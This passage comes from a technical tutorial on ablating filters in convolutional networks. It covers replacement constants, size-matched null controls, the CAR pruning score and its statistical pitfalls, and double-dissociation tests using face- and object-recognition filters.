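This is smallest when c is the mean of a, where it equals half of h times the variance of a. A filter that always outputs 5 has zero variance, so replacing its output with the mean does no damage.

These conditions can fail. In networks trained on small images in ten classes, Morcos and colleagues removed more and more feature maps and found that zeroing them did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. One possible reason is that filters followed by ReLU often output 0. If a filter outputs 0 on 95 images out of 100 and 10 on the other five, its mean is 0.5, a value it never produces. Zeroing the filter changes its output only on the five images, while setting it to its mean changes the output slightly on the 95 and greatly on the five.

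Li and Janson avoid the choice by searching for the constant that brings the ablated network's predictions as close as possible to the intact network's, starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step. They do this because replacing a part's output deletes information about the image and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, if a filter's output for a photograph of a bedroom is replaced with its output for a photograph of a beach, later layers may process the picture as a beach, or may receive a mixture of signals that no training image produced.

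No total method does less damage on average than replacing the part's output with the best constant. Using outputs from random images amounts to trying many constants and averaging the damage, and that average cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant. Since every total method deletes all of the part's information about the image, any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing.

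Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model, with sentences in which it had to supply the right name. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using its mean, and 17.7% as much as using its output from another input. The proportions could be quite different for image filters. Even the best constant may convey some false information. Researchers should choose it on different images from those used to measure the damage.

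### Unfamiliar internal states

A network learns from the internal states that its training images produce. Ablation can put it into a state that no training image produced, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examined this problem for text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Researchers measure a word's importance by removing it and seeing how the model's confidence changes, but the altered text is often unlike anything in the training data. The usual objection was that nobody could tell whether the lost word or the strange input made performance fall. Hase and colleagues thought this objection too weak, because for a given trained model, altering the text is clearly what changed the prediction.

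Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a model has learned to judge whether single words are positive or negative, and a researcher replaces a word with a blank marker. The marker never appeared in training, so the response to it depends largely on the model's random starting weights and its designer's choices. The same could be true of how later layers respond to a disabled filter, although Hase and colleagues did not study internal states.

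One proposal is to include texts with missing words in the training data, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. A counterpart for filters is channel dropout, which switches off random filters during training. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with half of its fifth-layer filters switched off in each batch. Removing one of these filters afterwards did much less damage to individual classes, and far fewer of the filters matched recognisable concepts. Dropout trains the network to work with filters missing, but it also produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to understand.

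Choosing only realistic values does not solve the problem either, because values that are each normal can form a combination that never occurs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric proof. Suppose that, for images of one class, the outputs of two units lie within a distance of 1 from some centre. One image gives (1, 0), measured from that centre, and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first output from one image and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside that limit.

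Such a departure can be harmless if later layers ignore it. It can also activate pathways that the network does not normally use, and these may even produce the behaviour that the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that the two cases are hard to tell apart because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeeded for the right reason, so a method for separating them cannot be tested against known answers.

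### The size-matched null

Researchers can still check whether another disturbance of the same size would do the same damage. Kousar and Zia (2026) did this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, but for whole blocks, each with many channels, rather than for single filters.

MambaVision is an image classifier that combines two kinds of block. Its attention blocks let each patch of the image draw on other patches, and its Mamba blocks read the patches in sequence. Each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The test has four steps:

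1. Record the mean output x̄ of each channel in a block, using 256 images.
2. Replace the block's output x with x̄ and measure accuracy. This adds the perturbation Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream.
3. Restore the block, shuffle the channels of Δ, add the shuffled version instead and measure accuracy again. Use the same shuffle for every image, then repeat with other shuffles and average.
4. Subtract: content effect C = null accuracy − real accuracy.

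If Δ is (3, −1, 0, 2), one shuffle gives (0, 3, 2, −1). Both have a length of √14 and enter the network at the same place, but the shuffled version no longer matches what the block computed. A positive C means the real ablation did more damage than the shuffled one. If C is close to zero, a disturbance of that size at that place accounts for the accuracy drop.

Kousar and Zia tested three sizes of MambaVision and two networks that use attention without Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and ten shuffles per block. All figures except the content share are percentage points:

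| Network | Mean damage per block | Mean C | Largest C, ignoring sign | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.010 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.037 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

For MambaVision-T, the 90% interval for the mean content effect runs from −0.044 to +0.016 points, well inside the margin of 0.10 that Kousar and Zia set before the main runs. Attention block L2B4 looked the most important. Ablating it did 1.13 points of damage, but its shuffled perturbations did 1.29, so it ranked high because the network is sensitive to perturbation at that position. Across the attention blocks, the damage from shuffled perturbations rose almost exactly in line with their size.

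The test does detect content in other networks. Ablating DeiT-Small's second attention layer caused a drop of 9.7 points and the null caused a drop of 5.4, so C was +4.2. The largest positive effect in Swin-T was +1.0. But the means in the table can hide large effects of opposite signs. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the ablation caused a drop of only 1.4 points and the null caused a drop of 10.1. Shuffling can move large values into channels that normally carry small ones, so the null may push activations further from their normal range than the ablation it is supposed to match.

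The content share compares the typical size of C with the typical damage, after correcting for noise. MambaVision-T and Swin-T have similar content shares. MambaVision-T's content effects are tiny largely because removing any one of its blocks does little damage.

Removing blocks together gave a very different result. In the three MambaVision networks, ablating all the Mamba blocks or all the attention blocks did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single ablations added together. Ablating all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T caused a 20.6-point drop, while the six separate drops added up to only about 3 points, which suggests redundancy between the blocks. Shuffled perturbations of all six caused a 7.8-point drop, even when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle throughout each stage to keep the blocks aligned. At least 12.8 points therefore depended on what the blocks computed. But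 for pairs of neighbouring blocks, aligned shuffles reproduced most of the extra damage.

### The protocol and its limits

Kousar and Zia turned their results into a procedure of eight steps:

1. Calculate the replacement means from the same kind of images as the test. With larger images, reusing the old means hid a mean content effect of 0.23 points.
2. Compare the ablated and intact networks on the same images, with a paired statistical test.
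3. Run several shuffles and a second kind of null, report C with an interval, and correct for the number of blocks tested. One block in Swin-T had a C of +1.65 with a single shuffle and +0.32 with ten.
4. Plot damage against the size of the perturbation to find fragile positions.
5. Average C over the blocks, test whether it lies within a margin fixed in advance, and scale the content effects by the damage.
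6. Report the probability and rank of the correct class as well as accuracy. Some ablations made MambaVision more confident while lowering its accuracy.
7. Ablate pairs and larger groups, with nulls that keep their perturbations aligned.
8. To test a particular mechanism, disable it everywhere at once, and confirm on a task known to need it that the method works.

Last, they examined the Mamba blocks' ability to adjust their processing to the image. Disabling this ability in one block of MambaVision-T caused a loss of at most 0.23 points. Disabling it in every Mamba block removed 20% to 32% of those blocks' total contribution, depending on the network's size. The same code removed almost all of a Mamba language model's ability to copy a sequence.

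The second null flips the signs of randomly chosen channels of Δ, so each channel keeps its usual scale. With this null, MambaVision-T had a mean content effect of −0.005, so harsh shuffling is unlikely to explain that model's result. However, about half of the channels keep their original sign, so this null is closer to the real ablation and a difference is harder to detect.

Both nulls match the size and place of the perturbation but not its direction. If later layers happen to be sensitive to the direction of the real perturbation, the comparison will count that sensitivity as content. The results also depend on the test images. One early Mamba block had a content effect of +0.08 on clean photographs and +4.07 on noisy ones. Kousar and Zia studied one family of hybrid networks, with one trained copy of each size. In those networks, the Mamba blocks always come before the attention blocks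 within a stage, so they could not separate the effect of a block's type from the effect of its position.

### Adapting the null to one filter

A single filter has only one channel, so there is nothing within it to shuffle. For the null, a researcher could swap perturbations between images. Suppose a filter's mean output is 2, and it outputs 6 on a bedroom and 1 on a beach. Replacing its output with the mean adds −4 on the bedroom and +1 on the beach. The null would give the bedroom another image's perturbation, perhaps the beach's +1. If each image's perturbation is used exactly once, the sizes match over the whole test set. Both the ablation and the null should act before the ReLU, because the null can produce negative values, which a ReLU never outputs.

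Swapping works less well for claims about one class. A bed filter responds strongly to bedrooms, so its perturbations there are large, and those borrowed from other classes would be too mild. Perturbations borrowed from other bedrooms would be too similar to the real one. For bedrooms it would be better to keep each image's own perturbation and add it to the map of another filter in the layer, which is also closer to Kousar and Zia's shuffle. The other filter should have a similar spread of outputs, to avoid the mismatch in DeiT-Small's first layer, and the test needs repeating with several such filters.

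Suppose setting the bed filter to its mean lowers accuracy on bedrooms by 15 points. If the null lowers it by 14, bedrooms are easy to disturb at that layer, and the loss is weak evidence about beds. If the null lowers it by 3, the other 12 points depend on what the filter computed. The estimate will be rough for a single class because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so each image changes accuracy by 2 points.

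Even a content effect of 12 points would not show which feature the filter responds to. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) notes that ablation studies try to determine whether a network uses a concept, not how it uses it.

### Removing random filters from the same layer

A simpler control is to remove other filters from the same layer in the same way. These filters serve the same purpose as comparison patients whose surgery spared the region under study. In a layer of 256 filters, a researcher can remove each one in turn and see where the bed filter ranks. If only three of the other 255 do at least as much damage to bedrooms, the bed filter is in the top 1.6%. To test a group of ten filters, the researcher can compare it with many random groups of ten.

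Zhou and colleagues ran this control on the fifth layer of their place-recognition AlexNet. For each class, they removed filters one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five filters lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets made a negligible difference. The damage should be measured on images that weren't used to choose the filters, because on the images that were, the chosen filters would seem more important than random ones partly through luck.

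They also compared removing single filters with removing random mixtures of all the filters in the layer. Removing a single filter did more damage to the class it affected most, but the difference in overall accuracy was very small. This suggests that class-specific information is concentrated in individual filters, at least in that network.

Random removal can damage a network. When Saikumar and Varghese pruned individual weights from MobileNet, a small image network, removing weights at random reduced accuracy much more than removing the smallest ones. A study therefore needs to run the random-removal control on the same network it is testing, removing the same number of filters and preferably ones with a similar spread of outputs.

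Comparing a filter with its neighbours cannot make up for a poor method of removal. If a researcher zeroes each filter in a layer in turn and ranks them by the damage, a filter that always outputs 5 may come near the top. Replacing each filter's output with its mean instead would move that filter to the bottom, because its output would not change.

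## Turning the accuracy drop into an importance score

Once a researcher has chosen how to remove a filter, the accuracy drop can serve as a score for ranking all the filters in a layer. Abbasi-Asl and Yu's classification accuracy reduction (CAR) is such a score. For filter i in layer L of a network N, it is

CAR(i, L) = Acc(N) − Acc(N without filter i of layer L)

Here, removing a filter means deleting it and its connections to the next layer, so a filter with constant output can get a high score.

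### The greedy algorithm

CAR was meant for compressing networks, and the compression algorithm works on one layer at a time:

1. Measure the accuracy of the network as it stands.
2. Remove one filter from the layer, measure accuracy again, and put the filter back. Do this for every filter left in the layer.
3. Permanently delete the filter with the lowest CAR.
4. Optionally, retrain the network for a short time.
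5. Return to step 1 with the smaller network, and stop when the layer has shrunk to the target size.

The algorithm is greedy because it makes the best immediate choice each time without looking ahead. It recalculates every score after each deletion because the scores depend on which other filters are present. Suppose filters P and Q detect the same edges, so that either can do the work of both, while filter R does something minor:

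| Filter | CAR in the intact layer | CAR after deleting P |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | – |
| Q | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deleting the two filters with the lowest original scores would remove P and Q and lower accuracy by 6 points. Recalculating the scores after deleting P shows that Q has become important, so the algorithm deletes R next. In their 2017 experiments, Abbasi-Asl and Yu found that deleting several low-scoring filters in one pass gave a worse network. *Bonsai* (2026), which scores filters by their weights, makes a similar argument for recalculating scores after pruning earlier layers.

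Q's weights and responses are the same in both columns, but its score rises from 0.1 to 5.9. A filter's CAR score therefore depends on which other filters are present in the network, and a report of the score should list them.

The algorithm is slow. Halving a layer of 96 filters takes 96 + 95 + … + 49 = 3,480 accuracy measurements, plus those of the network before each round. In *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability* (Abbasi-Asl and Yu, 2021), the journal version of the work, a round on AlexNet's first layer took 45 minutes on average and the whole layer took 72 hours. Deleting five filters per round reduced the total to 14 hours, with little or no loss of accuracy.

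### Results on AlexNet and ResNet-50

Abbasi-Asl and Yu calculated the scores on half of their ImageNet test images and measured the compressed network's accuracy on the other half. They compared CAR with two older indices, the average size of the weights leading into a filter and of those leading out of it. The table gives the number of filters left in each AlexNet layer when accuracy had fallen from 57% to 54%, as Abbasi-Asl and Yu reported it:

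| Layer | Original | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | CAR | CAR with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 90 | 88 | 82 | 58 |
| 2 | 256 | 223 | 217 | 189 | 153 |
| 3 | 384 | 342 | 334 | 287 | 214 |
| 4 | 384 | 332 | 346 | 279 | 225 |
| 5 | 256 | 220 | 222 | 171 | 176 |

CAR found more filters to delete in every layer. With retraining, many more filters could be deleted in the first four layers but slightly fewer in the fifth. The exact numbers vary between versions of the paper. For the first layer without retraining, the 2017 version gave 67 filters and the journal version gives 82.

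Deleting half of a layer by CAR left accuracy 16% (layer 5) to 25% (layer 2) higher than deleting by average outgoing weight, the best alternative. With retraining, accuracy was 50–52%. The comparison also included random deletion, repeated ten times. Random deletion can compete well when the network is retrained between deletions. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) pruned AlexNet with some retraining after each deletion. For the same computation saved, their best index beat random choice by only 0–4%.

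On LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, selecting filters by CAR and by outgoing weights gave similar accuracy but kept different filters. In the first layer, CAR kept eight filters, and the outgoing-weight index kept only four of those. A filter's survival therefore does not show that the task required that particular filter.

Abbasi-Asl and Yu also sorted the filters in AlexNet's second layer by eye into groups that responded to similar patterns. The algorithm had deleted 103 of the 256 filters and tended to leave at least one in each group, which they took as a sign that it identifies redundant filters. But deleting 40% of the filters at random would also leave at least one member of a group of eight more than 99.9% of the time. The survival of all eight filters for diagonal patterns and all six for the opposite diagonal is more striking. Random deletion would spare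 all fourteen less than one time in a thousand, although the researchers picked out these groups after seeing the result.

ResNet-50 is built from blocks with two parallel branches, whose outputs are added together. One branch is a shortcut that carries the block's input forward with little or no processing. Deleting all the filters in one layer of the other branch disables that branch. When Abbasi-Asl and Yu did this, accuracy fell by less than 15%, and by less than 5% with retraining. They attributed this to the shortcut, which still passes information to the next block. A low CAR in such a network may mean only that information could still pass through the shortcut, so scores from AlexNet and ResNet-50 are not directly comparable.

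### Naming a filter by its classes

The overall score hides which images suffer. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, therefore introduced a class-specific CAR, which is the same accuracy drop calculated on the images of one class c:

CARᶜ(i, L) = Accᶜ(N) − Accᶜ(N without filter i of layer L)

They proposed that the classes with the highest and lowest scores together give a "verbal interpretation" of the filter. Their evidence came from three filters in AlexNet's fifth layer, all among the most important there by ordinary CAR. For each filter, they listed the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring classes beside the nine image patches, out of a million, that activated it most.

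The first filter's top classes included steep arch bridges and soup bowls, and its patches showed smooth elliptical curves. Mailbags and altars ranked near the bottom. The second filter's top classes contained shapes such as the heads of insects or birds. The third filter's top classes were mostly single long objects, especially musical instruments such as the oboe and banjo.

The lists seem to fit the patches, but they cover only three of 256 filters and were matched by eye, with no count of how many others would have fitted as well. The classes that depend least on a filter are those with scores near zero, in the middle of the ranking. Abbasi-Asl and Yu describe the bottom classes as depending less on the filter, but class-specific CAR can be negative, and a class whose accuracy rises 8 points when the filter is removed is strongly affected by it.

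### How many classes would look important by chance

The highest of a thousand class scores will be high even if the filter does nothing for any particular class. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a net loss of four correct answers lowers a class's accuracy by 8 percentage points. Suppose that removing a filter gives each image a 2% chance of changing from right to wrong and the same chance of changing from wrong to right. On average, each class loses one correct answer and gains one, so the true effect on every class is zero.

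The probability that a class loses exactly a images and gains exactly b is

50! / (a! b! (50 − a − b)!) × 0.02ᵃ⁺ᵇ × 0.96⁵⁰⁻ᵃ⁻ᵇ

Adding this up over every case in which a exceeds b by at least four gives:

| Images lost and gained | Probability |
|---|---|
| 4 lost, 0 gained | 0.0056 |
| 5 lost, 0 gained | 0.0011 |
| 5 lost, 1 gained | 0.0010 |
| All other cases | 0.0005 |
| Total | 0.0082 |

With 1,000 classes, chance alone will make about eight lose 8 points or more, which is enough to fill a "top five" list. About eight others will gain as much and fill the "bottom five". Over a layer of 256 filters, chance would produce some 2,100 losses of that size.

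The result depends heavily on how many images change. If the chance of a change were 0.5% in each direction instead of 2%, a loss of four or more images would occur in only about one class for every ten filters. A study should therefore report how many images changed in each direction, because the net drop doesn't show this.

Several checks can separate real effects from chance:

- **New images.** Choose the five worst classes on half of the images and measure their drop on the other half. If they were chosen by luck, their average drop on the new images should be close to zero. Halving the data makes the first step noisier, though. With 25 images per class and the same 2% rates, about nine classes would lose 12 points or more.
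- **Repeated splits.** Repeat the division many times and count how often each class reaches the top five. This shows whether the list depends on a few images, but it adds no new evidence, because the splits reuse the same photographs.
- **Confidence intervals.** A class that loses five images and gains one has dropped 8 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −1 to 17.
- **Correction for many comparisons.** If a filter has no net effect on a class, each changed image is equally likely to have gone either way. Four losses and no gains then have a probability of 1 in 16. Testing 1,000 classes with an overall error rate of 5% requires a probability below 0.00005 for each, or 15 losses and no gains. That is a drop of 30 points.

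The last requirement is hard to meet with only 50 images per class, and the best remedy is to use more images. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bed filter, accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points, which is a net loss of 46 images at 200 images per class. If the network had lost 60 images and gained 14, the probability would be about 3 in 100 million, small enough to survive a correction for every filter-class pair in the layer.

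A result can also be real in one network and absent from the next, because training starts from random weights. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each of several levels of pruning. They pruned individual weights during training, so their experiment does not measure the effect of any one filter. For each class, they tested whether its accuracy relative to the overall accuracy differed between the pruned and unpruned copies, using a threshold of 0.05:

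| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

With 1,000 tests at that threshold, chance would produce about 50 significant classes, so false alarms could account for most of the 68 but only a small share of the 637.

Comparing single filters across training runs is harder, because filter 115 in one copy has no particular relation to filter 115 in another. To get around this, Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of their place-recognition AlexNet and used three of them to learn how a filter's responses relate to the class that its removal damages most. They then predicted the most damaged class for filters in the other two copies. The predictions were right for 38–39% of filters, while random guessing among the 365 classes would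 be right for 0.3%. Most of the predictions were wrong, but they would have done no better than guessing if the damage were random. This is better evidence that class-specific scores carry information about filters than three lists that match their patches.

### Cheaper indices and whether they agree

Because removing and testing every filter is slow, engineers usually estimate importance instead. The simplest estimates use only the weights. *SPRUNN* (2026) reports that the most popular criteria are still the size of a filter's weights and their similarity to those of other filters.

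Other indices estimate how much the loss would rise if the filter's output h were set to zero. The first-order Taylor index extends the slope of the loss at h in a straight line down to zero:

estimated change = |h × slope of the loss with respect to h|

One forward and one backward pass through the network provide both numbers for every filter. The estimate fails if the loss is curved. Suppose the loss is (h − 5)² and the filter's output h is 5. The slope there is zero, so the index is zero, but removing the filter would raise the loss to 25. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, uses the curvature instead, which is 2 here, and gets the correct answer, ½ × 2 × 5² = 25. Both indices estimate the effect of zeroing, so, like zeroing itself, they handle filters whose output never changes poorly.

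Molchanov and colleagues checked such estimates by removing each filter in turn and recording the absolute change in the loss. In *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on a more recent kind of network. The table shows the rank correlation, within a layer, between each index and the measured change. A value of 1 means both put the filters in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

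| Index | AlexNet, ImageNet (Molchanov and colleagues) | VGG-16, bird species (Molchanov and colleagues) | ResNet-32, small images in 100 classes (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Mean activation | 0.09 | 0.56 | – |
| First-order Taylor | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

No index was reliable on all three networks. Sun and colleagues' method, which also estimates how the effects of different weights interact, reached a correlation of 0.44 on ResNet-32. Filters from different layers are also hard to compare because their raw scores have different scales. On ResNet-32, the correlation for weight size ranged from −0.25 to 0.43 depending on how Sun and colleagues rescaled the layers.

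Agreement between two indices is weak support if both measure nearly the same thing. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*, compared four indices calculated from weights. In one layer of VGG-16, all four ranked the same eight filters as the least important, in slightly different orders. They also found that scores within a layer are often too close together to separate the filters, as they would be if four filters scored 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92.

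Even an exact measurement predicts only the immediate damage. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) trained 37,000 models and found that, in networks of ordinary size, the loss just after pruning had almost no correlation with the accuracy after retraining.

### Negative scores

A negative CAR means the network did better without the filter. This is often due to chance, since the calculation above produces as many gains as losses. Zhou and colleagues looked at the classes that gained from their ablations and found no meaningful pattern. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that accuracy on some classes improved after the removal of 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer of VGG-19.

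Removing a filter can also produce a real gain in a class's accuracy, because the network chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose a photograph of a dorm room scores 8 for "bedroom" and 7 for "dorm room", and a bed filter contributes 3 to the first score and 1 to the second. Without the filter, the scores are 5 and 6, so the network now classifies the photograph correctly. Accuracy on the "dorm room" class rises even though the filter had been raising that class's score.

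A filter with a large negative score can still be important to the network. Molchanov and colleagues pruned VGG-16 without retraining it or updating the ranking. The network stayed more accurate when they first removed the filters whose deletion changed the loss least, in either direction, than when they first removed those whose deletion lowered it most. They suggested that the large changes accumulate and make the network unstable. The CAR algorithm starts with the most negative scores, but it recalculates them after each deletion, which may prevent some of this instability. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) avoids negative scores by defining importance as the squared change in loss.

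### Accuracy, loss and rank

The choice of performance measure can also change which filter comes first. The usual loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class, so unlike accuracy it responds to confidence. A third measure is the rank of the right class among all the classes. Suppose that removing each of three filters affects a single image:

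| Filter removed | Probability of the right class | Images lost | Rise in loss | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 42% to 40%, first to second | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| T | 95% to 55%, still first | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| U | 15% to 10%, third to eighth | 0 | 0.41 | 5 |

Filter S is the most important by accuracy, T by loss and U by rank. Removing S had very little effect on the network's output, but it changed the answer because the image was borderline. Loss uses information from every image, so it can pick up effects that accuracy misses, although a rise in loss may reflect lower confidence with no change in any answer. If the three measures disagree about a filter, the accuracy drop alone is a poor basis for describing its role.

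Averaging over classes can also hide the damage that removing a filter does to one class. Morcos and colleagues found that removing selective filters tends to do less overall damage. The same was true in the network that Zhou and colleagues studied, but there removing these filters did more damage to the class most affected. Overall CAR would rank many of these filters near the bottom.

### Which claims a score can support

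A CAR clearly larger than its sampling error supports the first of the four claims, that this network loses accuracy on this test set without the filter. The second claim is that the filter matters more for some classes than for others. A class-specific CAR supports it if the difference between classes holds up on new images and after correction for the number of classes tested. Extending either claim to other networks requires more training runs.

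Neither score shows that a filter serves one function and not another, because the classes that lose the most accuracy may just be fragile. Removing other filters from the same network can test whether they are. The scores also don't identify the feature a filter detects, because a filter for long objects, for musical instruments or for the hands that hold them could put oboes and banjos at the top of the list of most damaged classes.

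## Testing for a double dissociation between groups of filters

A researcher can check whether the damaged classes are merely fragile by testing for a double dissociation between two groups of filters. The experiment takes only a few runs through the test images. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the groups, because a careless choice can guarantee part of the result.

### The procedure

Suppose that task X is recognising faces and task Y is recognising objects.

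1. Check that the intact network does both tasks well above chance.
2. Divide the images for each task into a selection set and a test set.
3. Using only the selection images, choose group A for task X and group B for task Y, with the same number of filters from the same layer.
4. Ablate group A and measure both tasks on the test images. Restore it, and do the same with group B.
5. Ablate many random groups of that size from that layer, measuring both tasks each time.
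6. Compare A's effect on task X with B's effect on task X, then do the same for task Y.

Step 1 matters because damage cannot impair an ability the network never had. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), decoders estimated two quantities from a network's responses. The researchers removed the part of the responses that carried one quantity and measured how much worse the decoder for the other became. They left a network out of their main correlation if its decoder did no better than a constant guess before any ablation. As a control, they removed random parts of the responses with the same number of dimensions, which serves the purpose of step 5.

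In step 3, some filters may qualify for both groups. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 filters, so a group of 20% contains about 102. Two unrelated groups of that size would share about 20 filters by chance. If the actual groups share many more, the layer probably has filters that matter for everything. The researcher can drop the shared filters from both groups but should report how many there were.

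Step 5 extends the random-filter control to both tasks. If removing random groups lowers object accuracy by 10 points and removing group A also lowers it by 10, then removing A harms object accuracy no more than removing random filters does.

### Reading the two-by-two table

The experiment yields four losses in performance, one for each combination of lesion and task. In the invented examples below, losses are in percentage points, and removing a random group of filters lowers performance on either task by about 3 points.

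| A on X | A on Y | B on X | B on Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | No dissociation |
| 40 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Single dissociation |
| 40 | 3 | 45 | 35 | Single dissociation |
| 30 | 10 | 60 | 80 | No double dissociation, because B does more damage to both tasks |
| 40 | 3 | 3 | 35 | Double dissociation |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 15 | Crossed result, though each lesion harms both tasks |

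In the second row, removing group B does no more damage than removing a random group, so there is no evidence that a lesion of this size can damage task Y. In the third row, the result could again be a resource artefact. Removing B may do the same kind of damage as removing A but more of it, with task Y impaired only by the greater damage.

The fourth row shows the same pattern as the two patients with different amounts of damage to one system. Each lesion harms a different task most, but B harms both tasks more than A does. In the last row, both lesions harm X more than Y, but the results still cross because A harms X more than B does, and B harms Y more than A does.

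To show a double dissociation, the researcher needs two separate results: A does reliably more damage than B on X, and B does reliably more damage than A on Y. A standard interaction test is not enough, because it only tests whether the difference between the lesions is larger on one task than on the other. In the fourth row, B does 30 points more damage than A on X and 70 points more on Y, which is an interaction of 40 points with no crossing.

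Each comparison uses the same images under both lesions, which makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 object images, only lesion B causes an error on 100 and only lesion A causes one on 50. The difference is 5 points, as in the last row. If either lesion were equally likely to cause the error on each of these 150 images, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 1.2 points, so a gap of 5 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

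### Faces and objects in one network

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, used lesions to study face recognition, which neuropsychologists had long argued over. They wanted to know why the human brain has separate regions for faces. One possibility is that separation is simply a good way to recognise both faces and other things, in which case a network trained on both might develop it too.

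They found that networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and that networks trained only on faces were poor at recognising objects. So the features learned for one task are of limited use for the other. They then trained one VGG-16 network on both 423 categories of object and the faces of 1,714 people, without reserving any filters for either task.

Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, describe the face filters in the last convolutional layer as the 20% whose removal most impaired face recognition, and the object filters as the 20% whose removal most impaired object recognition. Dobs and colleagues concluded that the network had segregated itself into systems for faces and objects. The segregation was especially pronounced in that layer.

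Miao and Dobs give the accuracy of the same network before and after each lesion:

| | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 92.54% | 52.34% |
| Without the task's own filters | 30.45% | 21.19% |

These are large losses, but they fill only two of the four cells, because each lesion's effect is reported only for its own task. The numbers would look the same if the face and object filters were largely the same, but a later step in the experiment makes that unlikely. Miao and Dobs retrained the network with its face filters permanently disabled, which let it recover, and then removed the original object filters. Object recognition suffered about as much as it had in the original network. If the two groups had mostly overlapped, most of the object filters would already have been disabled, and removing the rest would have changed little. This shows that the groups differ, but not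 how well the original network recognises objects without its face filters.

After the face lesion, the network still identified the person in 30% of the photographs, compared with the 0.06% expected from guessing among 1,714 people. The remaining four-fifths of the layer must therefore carry considerable information about faces. "Face filters" here means the filters whose loss most impairs face recognition, though many others may also contribute to it.

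The way the network was trained affects what a fall in either accuracy means. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, which used the same network to study why people see faces in things like clouds and sockets, reports that both tasks shared a single list of 2,137 possible answers. The network therefore had to tell faces from objects as well as one face from another. A lesion could lower face accuracy by making the network label a face as a teapot or by making it confuse two people. Counting how many of the wrong answers for faces were objects would distinguish these failures.

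The object collection had no "face" class, but many of its photographs contained faces. If a face lesion slightly lowered object accuracy, the network might have been using the people in the pictures as clues. Retesting object recognition on photographs without people would show whether the face filters contribute to recognising the objects themselves.

Dobs and colleagues also found varying degrees of segregation for other categories, including food and cars, so training can produce it for categories other than faces. The comparison with the brain is less settled for food than for faces. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, scanned the brains of eight people looking at photographs and identified two regions that respond selectively to food. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* disputes this interpretation,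 arguing that such regions respond to food as something one can pick up and handle. A dissociation between food and other objects in a network would be open to the same doubt, because sorting images into "food" and "objects" also sorts them by shape, size and how people use them.

### Comparing tasks that start at different levels

The intact network is right about 93% of faces and 52% of objects, so the same loss in points has a different meaning for each task. A fall of 50 points would leave face recognition at 43% and object recognition almost at zero. The usual remedy is to express each loss as a share of what there was to lose:

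proportion lost = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

With more than two thousand possible answers, chance accuracy is close to zero and can be ignored here. It matters when there are few possible answers. On a task with two options, where chance is 50%, a fall from 90% to 70% is a loss of 22% of the original accuracy but half of the accuracy above chance.

For the network that Miao and Dobs used, the choice of scale changes the comparison considerably:

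| | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in points | 62.09 | 31.15 |
| Proportion lost | 67% | 60% |
| Right answers per wrong answer, before and after | 12.4 to 0.44 | 1.10 to 0.27 |
| Factor by which that ratio fell | 28 | 4 |

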